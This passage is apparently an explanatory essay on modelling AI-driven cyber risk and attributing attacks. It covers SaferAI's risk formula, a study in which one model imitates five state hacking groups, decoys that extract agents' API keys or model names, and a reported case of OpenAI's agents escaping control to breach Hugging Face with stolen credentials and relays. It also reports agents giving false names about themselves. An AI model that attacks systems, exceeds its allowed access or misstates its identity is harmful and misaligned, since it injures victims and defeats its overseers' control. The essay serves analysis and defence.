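The yearly damage from one kind of attack depends on how many people attempt it, how often they try, how often they succeed and what each success costs the victim. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, estimates these four factors with and without AI to work out how much damage AI adds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks. Their formula is

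annual risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success.

Small changes compound when four factors are multiplied. If AI raised each factor by half, the risk would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Uncertainty compounds too. If each factor could end up anywhere from unchanged to doubled, the risk could end up anywhere from unchanged to 16 times as high (2⁴).

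### The estimate without AI

The first step is to choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives its members similar advice. SaferAI chose nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. In two pairs, the scenarios differ only in the size of the target, so that SaferAI could see whether AI helps attackers take on larger organisations.

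The best-documented scenario is ransomware against small firms. Criminal groups of about ten people break in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steal data, encrypt the firm's files and demand money. The freight company, with two hundred employees, is about the right size to be a target.

The next step is to estimate the four factors for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incomplete public records. Murray and colleagues found no direct figures for how many attempts each group makes per year, so they made three rough calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. They chose 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500.

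To estimate an attack's chance of success, they went through the ATT&CK tactics and kept those whose failure would end the attack. They estimated a 60% chance of getting into the network, 50% of running malicious code and 70% of gaining higher privileges. Multiplying these by the probabilities for the remaining steps gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack works.

The harm per success is about $0.8 million. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. With ten groups, the result is

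10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The estimate is roughly consistent with reported ransom totals. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this line of crime earned as much as these groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million for 2024. But changing only the number of attempts to 75 or 500 would change the estimated annual risk to $38 million or $256 million, respectively.

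### Asking experts what AI changes

Nobody has measured how AI changes each factor, so SaferAI asked experts to infer it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. Murray and colleagues reviewed more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by the fastest human team's solving time. BountyBench uses 40 real flaws for which software makers had paid rewards.

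SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One type of question asked how likely the attacking group would be to move from one machine to another inside a small firm's network if an AI could solve every Cybench task up to a certain difficulty. For each factor and difficulty level, the experts gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert had 50 estimates to make. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one such study costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

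That is why the human experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five simulated experts with different backgrounds. In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

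The last step combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the results show how likely different totals are.

If each of the four factors in the invented example is equally likely to rise by any multiple from 1 to 2, a simulation would put about 90% of the results between 2.4 and 8.9, with an average of 5.1. Results near 1 or 16 would almost never occur, because all four factors would have to be near the same end of their range.

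That reassurance depends on the factors being independent. If they always rose and fell together, 90% of the results would lie between 1.2 and 14.5, and the average would be 6.2. Real factors probably move together to some extent, since an attack that becomes more profitable will attract more attackers. In each run, SaferAI draws all the values from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together, but it otherwise treats the factors as independent.

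### Results for nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI would help attackers personalise emails and research victims. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios.

The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowers the average regardless of how AI affects attackers.

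The effect is easy to reproduce. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the most likely number of groups without AI is 10, with limits of 5 and 60. The mean is 17.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract more groups might raise the most likely number to 12 but narrow the limits to 8 and 20, which lowers the mean to about 12.7. The two falls in estimated risk are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders spies or large ransomware groups.

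For small-firm ransomware, the most likely values were as follows. "Saturated" means that the AI can solve essentially every task in both benchmarks.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | Benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
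| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The figures in the last two columns come from the simulated experts. Their estimate for running malicious code is slightly lower for the stronger AI, which makes little sense because the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can.

Multiplying the late-2025 increases in the first five rows gives about a 1.9-fold increase. Yet the most likely total in the simulation was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million without AI. The results differ because the simulated experts' ranges for some steps extend much further below the most likely value than above it. For getting into the network, the most likely value is 66% and the range is 18% to 93%. Multiplying several such ranges together usually gives a low result.

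SaferAI measures uplift differently from both comparisons, dividing the average risk with AI by the average risk without it. The fairest comparison among the printed totals is between the two levels of AI, since the same simulation produced both. The most likely total rises from $103 million to $196 million when both benchmarks are saturated, again about 1.9 times. But the range is very wide, from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion for the AI of late 2025 alone.

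The human experts expected much larger increases in this scenario than the simulated experts did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. If the humans are closer to the truth, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may understate the effect of AI.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They think the results may still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. The espionage result suggests treating comparisons with caution too, because a quirk in how the simulated experts state their ranges can reverse the direction of a change.

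### What happens when the benchmarks run out

The late-2025 column is already out of date. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks. By autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks Anthropic ran. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the saturated column probably fits Cybench better now.

BountyBench is harder to judge. SaferAI used the 12.5% score of an OpenAI coding agent that solved five tasks when given three tries at each. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the public leaderboard had no results for newer models, so they probably underestimated the AI then available.

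The score also depends on the agent's task. The 12.5% is for detection, which means finding a flaw without being told where it is. At the benchmark's launch, Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) reported scores of up to 67.5% for exploiting a specific flaw and up to 90% for fixing one. SaferAI chose detection as the hardest and most relevant task, but the criminals in its ransomware scenario scan for known flaws. Exploitation, where AI already scored far higher, seems a closer match for what they do.

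Public results are still sparse. Stanford AIMS Lab's results database, *BountyBench*, lists ten agents but has only 28% of the possible results, too few to show how close current AI is to saturating the benchmark. The missing results matter because the human experts' risk estimates depended much more on BountyBench than on Cybench.

The risk estimate stops rising once an AI solves every task, so an AI that only just solves the hardest task gets the same estimate as one that could do ten times as much. The $196 million is therefore the highest estimate SaferAI's mapping from scores to risk can produce, not a forecast for the strongest AI available today.

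Even before that point, turning a score into a difficulty level loses information. The agent solved five BountyBench tasks, which were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's ranking from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks, starting from the easiest, had ranks that added up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three much harder ones.

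Some factors have little to do with either benchmark. SaferAI linked ransom negotiations to Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some evidence of how well an attacker can encrypt files. Several experts doubted that an AI's skill at coding would carry over to negotiating. SaferAI plans to add other evidence, including results from cyber ranges and records of real incidents.

### Trying a step again

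SaferAI's formula assigns each step of an attack a single probability of success, and a step either works or fails. If an attack has eight steps and each works 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸).

An AI agent can try again cheaply. With k independent tries at each of n steps, the chance of success is

[1 − (1 − p)^k]^n,

where p is the chance that one try works. With three tries, the chance of getting past a step rises from 60% to 93.6%, and the chance of completing all eight rises to 59%. The attacker is no more skilled at any step, but succeeds 35 times as often.

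Murray and colleagues asked the experts for one probability covering every use of a tactic during the attack, so an expert could include retries in the estimate. But the expert would have to work out the effect of retries mentally, and that effect depends heavily on why attempts fail.

Suppose that 30% of the time a step is impossible, for example because the firm has installed the patch and has no other weakness. Otherwise, each try works about 86% of the time, so the overall chance for a single try is still 60%. Three tries now raise the chance of completing the step only to about 70%, and the whole attack succeeds 5.6% of the time. Even unlimited tries could not raise this above 5.8% (0.7⁸). In one cyber-range experiment, tens of thousands of attempts failed.

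The experts also noted that trial and error might raise alarms. If the defenders throw the attacker out after one in five failed tries, the success rate with three tries at each step falls from 59% to 28%.

| What happens at each of the eight steps | Whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One try | 1.7% |
| Three independent tries | 59% |
| Three tries, with a 20% chance of expulsion after each failure | 28% |
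| Three tries, with the step impossible 30% of the time | 5.6% |
| Three tries that all succeed or all fail together | 1.7% |

A fixed probability also leaves out differences between victims. Suppose each step works 80% of the time against half of all firms, which are weak, and 40% of the time against the other half, which are strong. The average for one step is still 60%, but the average chance of completing all eight is 8.4%, because nearly all the successes are against weak firms. An attacker who has passed the first step is probably inside a weak firm, so the second step is more likely to work.

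SaferAI accounts for this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In this example, the correct answers for the first three steps would be 60%, 67% and 72%. An expert who thinks of an average firm each time would answer 60% for every step, and the resulting overall probability would be one-fifth of the correct one.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

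SaferAI's main argument for publishing numbers is that readers can then criticize the assumptions behind them. A reader who thinks that 200 attempts a year is too low can substitute another figure and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible with a statement that AI "significantly" raises cyber risk. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can turn out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses barely change, its makers know they have to revise it.

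*Quantitative AI risk assessment* supports this with the history of nuclear safety. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. One technical adviser had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The report drew heavy criticism, and the commission rejected part of it in 1979. But the report had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators worried about. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such events.

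There is also little published work to compare with SaferAI's. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few risk models explain how an AI's hacking ability would lead to harm. AI companies test that ability, but a regulator can't use a test score alone to estimate how much damage to expect.

Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's summary, replies that the nuclear comparison is weak because nuclear risk estimates relied much more on modelling. A reactor's pumps and valves also don't respond to the estimate. In cybercrime, a profitable attack attracts more attempts, and rising losses lead firms to spend more on defence, but SaferAI's figures hold defences constant. Fabien also lists possibilities that the formula omits and that could greatly change the total, such as government intervention or defenders using AI to fix their own flaws first.

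His alternative is to show experts the AI and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year, so that they can take all of these possibilities into account. He suspects that careful answers to narrow questions add little if most of the uncertainty is in how to combine them. If experts agree on every step but would disagree about the total, the formula SaferAI chose hides their disagreement and makes the result look more certain than it is.

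SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and cites older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates. It argues that two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, which would be hard to notice without a written scenario. It accepts that the fixed defences are probably the approach's biggest weakness, and that it has not yet checked its risk models against real incidents. It doesn't know whether the gain from narrower questions outweighs the loss from multiplying the answers.

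The objection about false precision is strongest for the dollar totals. A figure of $102 million looks exact, but another plausible number of attempts could more than double it. Ratios between the estimates with and without AI are somewhat safer, because an error in the number of attempts cancels out if it affects both estimates equally.

The breakdown of the risk, which a direct estimate of the total wouldn't provide, may be the most useful part for a defender. About 80% of the harm to a small firm comes from recovery, so restoring systems quickly would help even if the estimated number of attacks were wrong by a factor of five. The breakdown also shows where attacks most often fail. A step's share of the difficulty is the logarithm of its chance of success divided by the logarithm of the chance for the whole attack. Without AI, running malicious code accounts for about 25% of the difficulty,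 getting in for 19% and gaining higher privileges for 13%. The human experts thought the AI of late 2025 changed this order, so that gaining privileges went from being a bigger obstacle than moving between machines to a smaller one.

SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare the results. Suppose experts agree on every factor and the formula gives $100 million, but they expect $1 billion when asked directly. They would then have to explain what the formula leaves out, and SaferAI could add it.

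## Attribution from an attacker's methods

A company that has just been breached can't use base rates to identify the attacker. Investigators usually start with very little evidence. After the theft, the freight company's staff might have one malicious attachment, a server address and a list of copied files.

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) organises such clues by describing each step of an intrusion as an adversary using a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (such as a server or an email account) against a victim. These four features form the corners of a diamond, and the lines between them show where knowing one feature can help an analyst find another. In the basic model, no line joins the adversary to the victim, so the analyst has to get from one to the other through the capability or the infrastructure.

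At the freight company, the capability is the attachment and the zero-day, the infrastructure is the rented server, and the adversary is unknown. Caltagirone and colleagues expect the adversary to be unknown in most cases when an intrusion is first discovered. An analyst could look for other companies whose computers have contacted the same server. If the police identified the man in one of those cases, the analyst has a lead, though someone else may have rented the server since.

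Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. At the technical level, investigators ask how the attack worked. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was, including what the attacker wanted and how much preparation it took. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Evidence at one level can expose a mistake at another. If the code pointed to a spy agency but the attacker took only payroll records, an investigator would have reason to re-examine the code.

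### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. Researchers found code in it that resembled the work of North Korean and Chinese groups. The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in a finished program, listing the tools that built it, and the record in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a Lazarus program.

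Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the record described much older tools than those used to build Olympic Destroyer. Someone had copied the record from the Lazarus program as a false flag, meaning evidence that an attacker plants to make investigators blame someone else.

The attackers' infrastructure was better evidence of who they were. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, started with a malicious Word document linked to the Olympic Destroyer attack and found others made with the same tool. He traced the servers behind them to a domain name that the FBI had listed in 2016, after hackers targeted election systems in two US states. US prosecutors later charged an officer of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the election hacking. In 2020, they charged six officers of the same unit over a series of attacks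 that included Olympic Destroyer.

The forged evidence was in the capability corner of the diamond, and the evidence that held up was in the infrastructure corner. Anyone who has a Lazarus program can copy a record from it, but an attacker must gain control of another group's server before using it.

### Stating how sure an analyst is

Caltagirone and colleagues give every feature its own confidence value, so an analyst can be nearly certain about the server and unsure who rented it. They let each organisation define the scale. They also suggest lowering confidence as evidence ages, because attackers change their tools and servers.

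US intelligence agencies' 2018 guide to cyber attribution defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for anyone else is only circumstantial. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points to one attacker, but there are significant gaps.

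A trace is strong evidence against a group only if other attackers seldom leave it. The rule for updating the odds is

odds after the trace = odds before × (chance that the group leaves it ÷ chance that another attacker leaves it).

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain group is responsible, which is odds of 1 to 4. The group leaves a certain trace in 80% of its attacks, and other attackers leave it in 5% of theirs. Finding the trace in this attack multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the chance to 80%. If other attackers leave the trace in 40% of their attacks, the odds only double and the chance rises to 33%.

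Shared tools raised that second figure long before AI agents existed. Spies, criminals and professional security testers all use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for controlling computers inside a network, so finding it is weak evidence of who is responsible. False flags also raise the figure, because they put one group's traces into another group's attacks.

### One model with five personas

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synthetic APTs* that AI agents may make attribution based on techniques much less reliable, because individuals can now operate like state hacking groups. They had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, imitate five such groups.

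Each persona was a prompt of about 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, which the researchers built from the group's page in MITRE's catalogue. It described the group's aims and typical techniques and gave example commands. Everything else was the same for all five personas, including the scaffold, a general prompt on how to run an attack, and the operator's message for each network.

The agents attacked two cyber ranges. The enterprise range imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, some of which still had default passwords. The military range had about 15 machines, split between a healthcare provider and a government agency, with firewalls separating the parts of each network. An AI defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack, which lasted about five and a half hours.

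Each persona attacked each range twice, once with Opus 4.6 as the defender and once with alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 runs.

| Persona | Group's sponsor | Machines taken on the enterprise range (Opus / alias2-mini defending) | Observed techniques found in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | Russia (GRU) | 6 / 12 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
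| APT29 | Russia (foreign intelligence service) | 3 / 6 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT41 | China | 4 / 11 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| APT44 | Russia (GRU) | 2 / 10 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 8 / 10 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten enterprise runs as compromises, but one is doubtful. Their definition requires an attacker either to control the system that manages the network's accounts or to take at least three machines by moving through the network. The APT44 persona took only two firewalls when Opus was defending.

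On the military range, the attackers took no machines in nine of the ten runs. Eight of those runs count as successful defences, and the other counts as a draw because the attacker crashed the range's console. In the remaining run, the APT44 persona took two machines after the defender's session had ended, which the researchers call a marginal defence. The network's layout mattered more than the persona.

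The agents opened their attacks in much the same way under every persona, by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. Balassone and colleagues say this happened in every run, with a small discrepancy in that their own list for one military run with the APT29 persona leaves out one of the two scanning techniques.

The agents also shared a method that none of the group profiles described. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, they took over Velociraptor, a program the defender used to manage and inspect its machines, and sent their own commands through it.

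### Does attribution from techniques collapse?

The researchers conclude that an agent can imitate a state group well enough for analysts to mistake it for the real group, which would let almost anyone frame another country. They also conclude that agents given different personas are "too generic" to tell apart. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because an investigator who sees a generic attack has little reason to blame the wrong country and is more likely to decide that the evidence doesn't identify anyone.

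Balassone and colleagues reconcile the two by saying that the agents behaved alike early on and more distinctively later. Their results only partly support this. The researchers treat logging in with stolen password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) as distinctive of the APT28 persona, but also list it for runs with the APT41, APT44 and Lazarus personas.

The match of 55–80% is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because the researchers scored the agents against the same profiles they had put in the prompts. An agent given APT29's typical techniques, with sample commands, then used many techniques from that profile. This shows that the agent can follow a description, but an analyst also needs to know whether its behavior resembles APT29's more than any other attacker's.

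Balassone and colleagues don't report how well each persona matched the other four groups, but the technique lists they publish suggest that the personas would often have matched those groups well. By a rough count, the Lazarus persona used 26 techniques from its own group's list. All but two are also on at least one other group's list, and about four in five are on APT29's.

A run with no persona would have been an even more useful comparison. If an ordinary agent's techniques matched APT44's profile 60% of the time, the APT44 persona would have added nothing to the score. The same team had already tested such an agent on both ranges, but Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, measured its success by the number of machines it took over, so their results don't show how closely its techniques matched any profile. If the logs still exist, someone could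 score them against all five profiles.

The convergence is more convincing, but some of it probably comes from the setup. All 20 attacks used the same model, scaffold and general prompt. None of the agents knew the network in advance, so they had to start by scanning it, as a person would. The takeover of Velociraptor relied on a preset password, and a human intruder who found it might well have used it too.

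The model that ran the attacks also wrote the reports listing the techniques, and a person then checked the reports against the logs. Balassone and colleagues don't say whether that person knew which persona the agent had. A stronger test would be to give analysts the logs without the personas and ask them to name the group. With five personas, random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

The imitation also left out much of what investigators use. The agents wrote no custom malware, didn't hide their communications and didn't remove evidence. The APT29 prompt described a group that stays hidden for months or years, but the agent had less than six hours. On each range, every attack started from the same machine and hit the same victim, so the experiment changed part of the Diamond Model's capability corner and held the infrastructure and victim corners fixed. Someone who wanted to frame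 APT29 would also need plausible servers and a victim that Russian intelligence would care about.

Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI agents for cybersecurity, although the paper declares no competing interests. This interest is a reason to want independent replication. The researchers mention a preliminary test with another scaffold, in which the APT28 and APT29 personas again scored within the 55–80% range, but two of the paper's co-authors helped develop that scaffold.

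The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a match with a group's published list of techniques should now count for very little. If any attacker can give an agent that list, someone else may be almost as likely as the group to leave the same traces, in which case a match barely changes the odds that the group was responsible. Careful analysts lose less from this than the paper suggests, because Strom and colleagues at MITRE had already advised against attributing attacks from techniques alone.

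False flags may also become more common. The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer needed a Lazarus program and enough skill to alter their own to forge the evidence. Anyone can now copy a group's profile from a public website into a prompt. This forgery would be much cruder, but it might still mislead a company that has only a list of techniques as evidence.

### Mistakes that people still make

An operator can still make mistakes when an AI agent carries out the intrusion. One of the five Chinese army officers in the US indictment hacked under the alias UglyGorilla, which had appeared years earlier on a public Chinese military forum. That case is much older than AI agents, but people who run agents still register accounts, rent servers and choose names.

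Agents can also create new slips. In the DeepSeek campaign, it was the agent that exposed the files showing that its operator spoke Chinese.

An old alias is stronger evidence than the use of Chinese because it can lead to records from before the person had any reason to hide. Hundreds of millions of people speak Chinese, and an attacker could easily have a model write notes in a language the attacker doesn't know. Someone else could still adopt a known hacker's alias, so investigators need other evidence as well.

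We also can't tell from these cases how often operators make such slips, because an operator who made none would probably remain unidentified, and the case wouldn't appear among the successful attributions.

Defenders can try to trick an attacking agent into revealing identifying information. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a decoy that changes its fake responses according to what the agent does. In tests on eight agents made for security testing, the decoy obtained an API key in 18.8% of runs. An API key is a secret code that a provider uses to recognise a customer, so it can lead investigators to an account. If the attacker is using stolen access, though, the account will belong to another victim. The agents' resistance depended on whether the model recognised a deceptive request and whether the scaffold kept secrets out of the model's reach.

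### Fingerprinting the model and the scaffold

An agent's behaviour may help to identify the agent even if it is a poor guide to the group behind it. The opening shared by the 20 persona runs could partly come from Opus 4.6 or its scaffold, and an analyst could learn to recognise such a pattern. Testing this would require running other models on the same ranges.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, designed decoy services for this kind of identification. Each decoy offers the attacker something that looks valuable, such as fake credentials, but requests information first. Some prompt the agent to name its model, as if the connection required it. Others have it write a short text, such as a note explaining a planned change to a system.

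The writing helps identify the model behind an attack because models differ in wording and in the details they include. A program breaks each text into runs of two to five characters, gives more weight to the unusual ones, and looks for the known model whose writing is most similar. To add a new model, the defender needs only a few samples of its writing.

The researchers tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack. The names that agents gave identified the right model in 84–90% of runs, depending on the decoy. The writing alone identified the right model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Using the name where there was a valid one, and the writing otherwise, raised accuracy to 90–92%. This combined accuracy hardly changed when the attackers used a scaffold or were given a kind of task missing from the training data.

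In 32% of runs, agents gave a false name at least once without being told to, usually the name of a retired model. One agent running Grok 4.6 identified itself 123 times under 41 names, counting variant spellings as one name. An analyst who believed the first name each agent gave would have been right in 76% of runs. Ignoring names on a list of common false ones raised this to 89%.

Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give a particular false name. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, but identification by writing fell only from 81% to 77%. (The starting figure is higher than in the main test partly because there were fewer models and only one kind of attack.) The researchers didn't tell the models to change how they wrote. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well identification by writing would work if an attacker asked for a different style or had a second model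 rewrite every text.

Scaffolds leave different traces. Some hide part of a password before the model sees it, which becomes apparent when the agent tries to log in with the shortened version. Scaffolds also differ in how long they wait for a slow response and in whether they run several tasks at once. Pasquini and colleagues used a decoy that checks for these differences and identified the right one of four scaffolds in 92% of runs. Three of the six errors came from sessions with only four to six requests.

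Other studies find that models have recognisable habits. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified the models behind web-browsing agents from their actions on a page. Their best F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 96% across 14 models. However, they assumed the website already knew the visitor was an AI agent. A real victim may first have to tell an agent apart from a person or an ordinary script.

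Some attribution methods need more control than a victim has. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies whether an agent can pass off an open-weight model as GPT-4o, but its method relies on giving the agent its instructions. The freight company can't instruct an intruder's agent and sees only what the agent does on the company's network.

Pasquini and colleagues have also tested decoys in a small trial on real networks, where they recorded an attack that they attribute to DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own scaffold. Neither the model nor the scaffold was in their laboratory experiments. The researchers have no large-scale results yet, and attackers may learn to recognise the decoys now that the method is public.

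Such a fingerprint fills in part of the capability corner. If the freight company learned that its intruder had used a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, the adversary corner would still be blank, because anyone can download both. The finding would be more useful if the same unusual combination had appeared in another attack that used the same server. It would also help if the model ran only on its maker's computers, because investigators would then know which company to ask for records.

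## Identifying an AI attacker and the party responsible

Learning which model the intruder had used would only partly answer the freight company's question, "Who did it?" When an AI may be involved, that question includes four others.

1. Was an AI agent carrying out the attack?
2. Which model was it?
3. Who ran the agent?
4. Who answers for the damage?

In the second freight story, the answers might be yes, a DeepSeek model, the man, and the man together with anyone who paid him. Each answer needs different evidence. Traces on the company's network may show that an agent was at work, but the model and the operator are usually much easier to identify from records the company doesn't have. The fourth question also depends on the law, especially if the operator never wanted an attack.

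### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found each other

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face could tell that its attacker was an AI but not who was responsible for it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced that an autonomous agent system had run the intrusion from end to end. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events, spread over a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and had seen the attacker's command channel move between public services. The scaffold looked to them like one made for security research, but they didn't know which model it ran, or whether that was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. They reported the intrusion to the police.

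OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own network logs, but didn't know that its agents had attacked anyone outside the company. OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
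| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service, and contacts Hugging Face again |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them. This match alone didn't prove that OpenAI's agents were the attacker, since some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed online for anyone to copy. But Hugging Face had also found the same outside storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server, and three matches of different kinds are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

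The companies' first public accounts matched less closely. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a zero-day, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report shows that the agents used all three.

The identification also involved some luck. The July 19 alert came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents behind that activity had been harder to notice, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

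### If the operator had stayed silent

Hugging Face would still have had leads if OpenAI had said nothing, but those leads could easily have misled an investigator. The storage account belonged to someone whose credentials the agents had found online, so it led to another victim. The hostname led to OpenAI, but attackers often send their traffic through other organisations' machines. These agents had themselves used a customer's application on the cloud service Modal as a relay. An investigator could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was a victim too.

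The police could have asked OpenAI for its logs, which would probably have settled the matter, but they would first have needed a reason to think the logs were worth requesting.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders don't hear about every incident. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 of those incidents. A loss of control isn't necessarily a successful attack, and some of the unreported incidents may have affected nobody outside OpenAI.

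Suppose a stranger had attacked Hugging Face with an open-weight model on rented computers. No provider would have held transcripts of the attack. The company renting out the computers might have known who paid for them, but not what the customer had told the agent to do. Decoys like those Pasquini and colleagues tested might have identified the model. To find the operator, investigators would have needed ordinary evidence such as payments, reused servers and mistakes.

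The actual case was unusually easy to resolve once OpenAI looked. OpenAI had developed the models, hosted them and run the agents, so it could answer the second and third questions together from its own records.

### Signs of AI in an attacker's code

Hugging Face had a detailed log of a very busy attack. Other investigators may have only a program the attacker wrote, as Google did in its May 2026 zero-day case. Criminals had built an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a tool for managing computer systems. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit. Google's researchers cited as evidence an invented severity score, textbook formatting, detailed help menus and explanatory notes like those in teaching material.

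The invented score is probably the best of these signs. Defenders use severity scores to decide which known flaws to fix first, so a criminal has little reason to make one up for a flaw that nobody else knows about. Tidy formatting and help menus are weaker signs because careful programmers produce them too.

Google also concluded that the criminals hadn't used its own model, Gemini, which rules out one of many possible answers to the second question. The signs concern only how someone found the flaw and wrote the program. They don't show that an agent chose the targets or would have launched the attack, so on this evidence the case is an assisted attack.

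Some malware contacts an AI model while running, which leaves investigators more direct evidence. PROMPTSPY, a program that gives attackers access to Android phones, sends requests to Gemini to work out what is on the screen and where to tap. An investigator who finds one of these requests can ask Google about the account behind it.

Investigators occasionally get hold of the attacker's own files. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that Gambit Security gained access to an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and permissions the attacker had given Claude Code.

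### Why most positive signs can be false alarms

A sign that appears in nearly every AI attack may still be misleading if AI attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 of the others would raise about 10 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms would be wrong.

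The same calculation works for signs of AI. Suppose that AI agents run 5% of intrusions, and that a certain sign appears in 90% of those and in 10% of the intrusions that people run. (All three figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 intrusions, agents run 50, and the sign appears in 45 of them. People run the other 950, and it appears in 95 of those. The chance that an intrusion with the sign is AI-run is therefore

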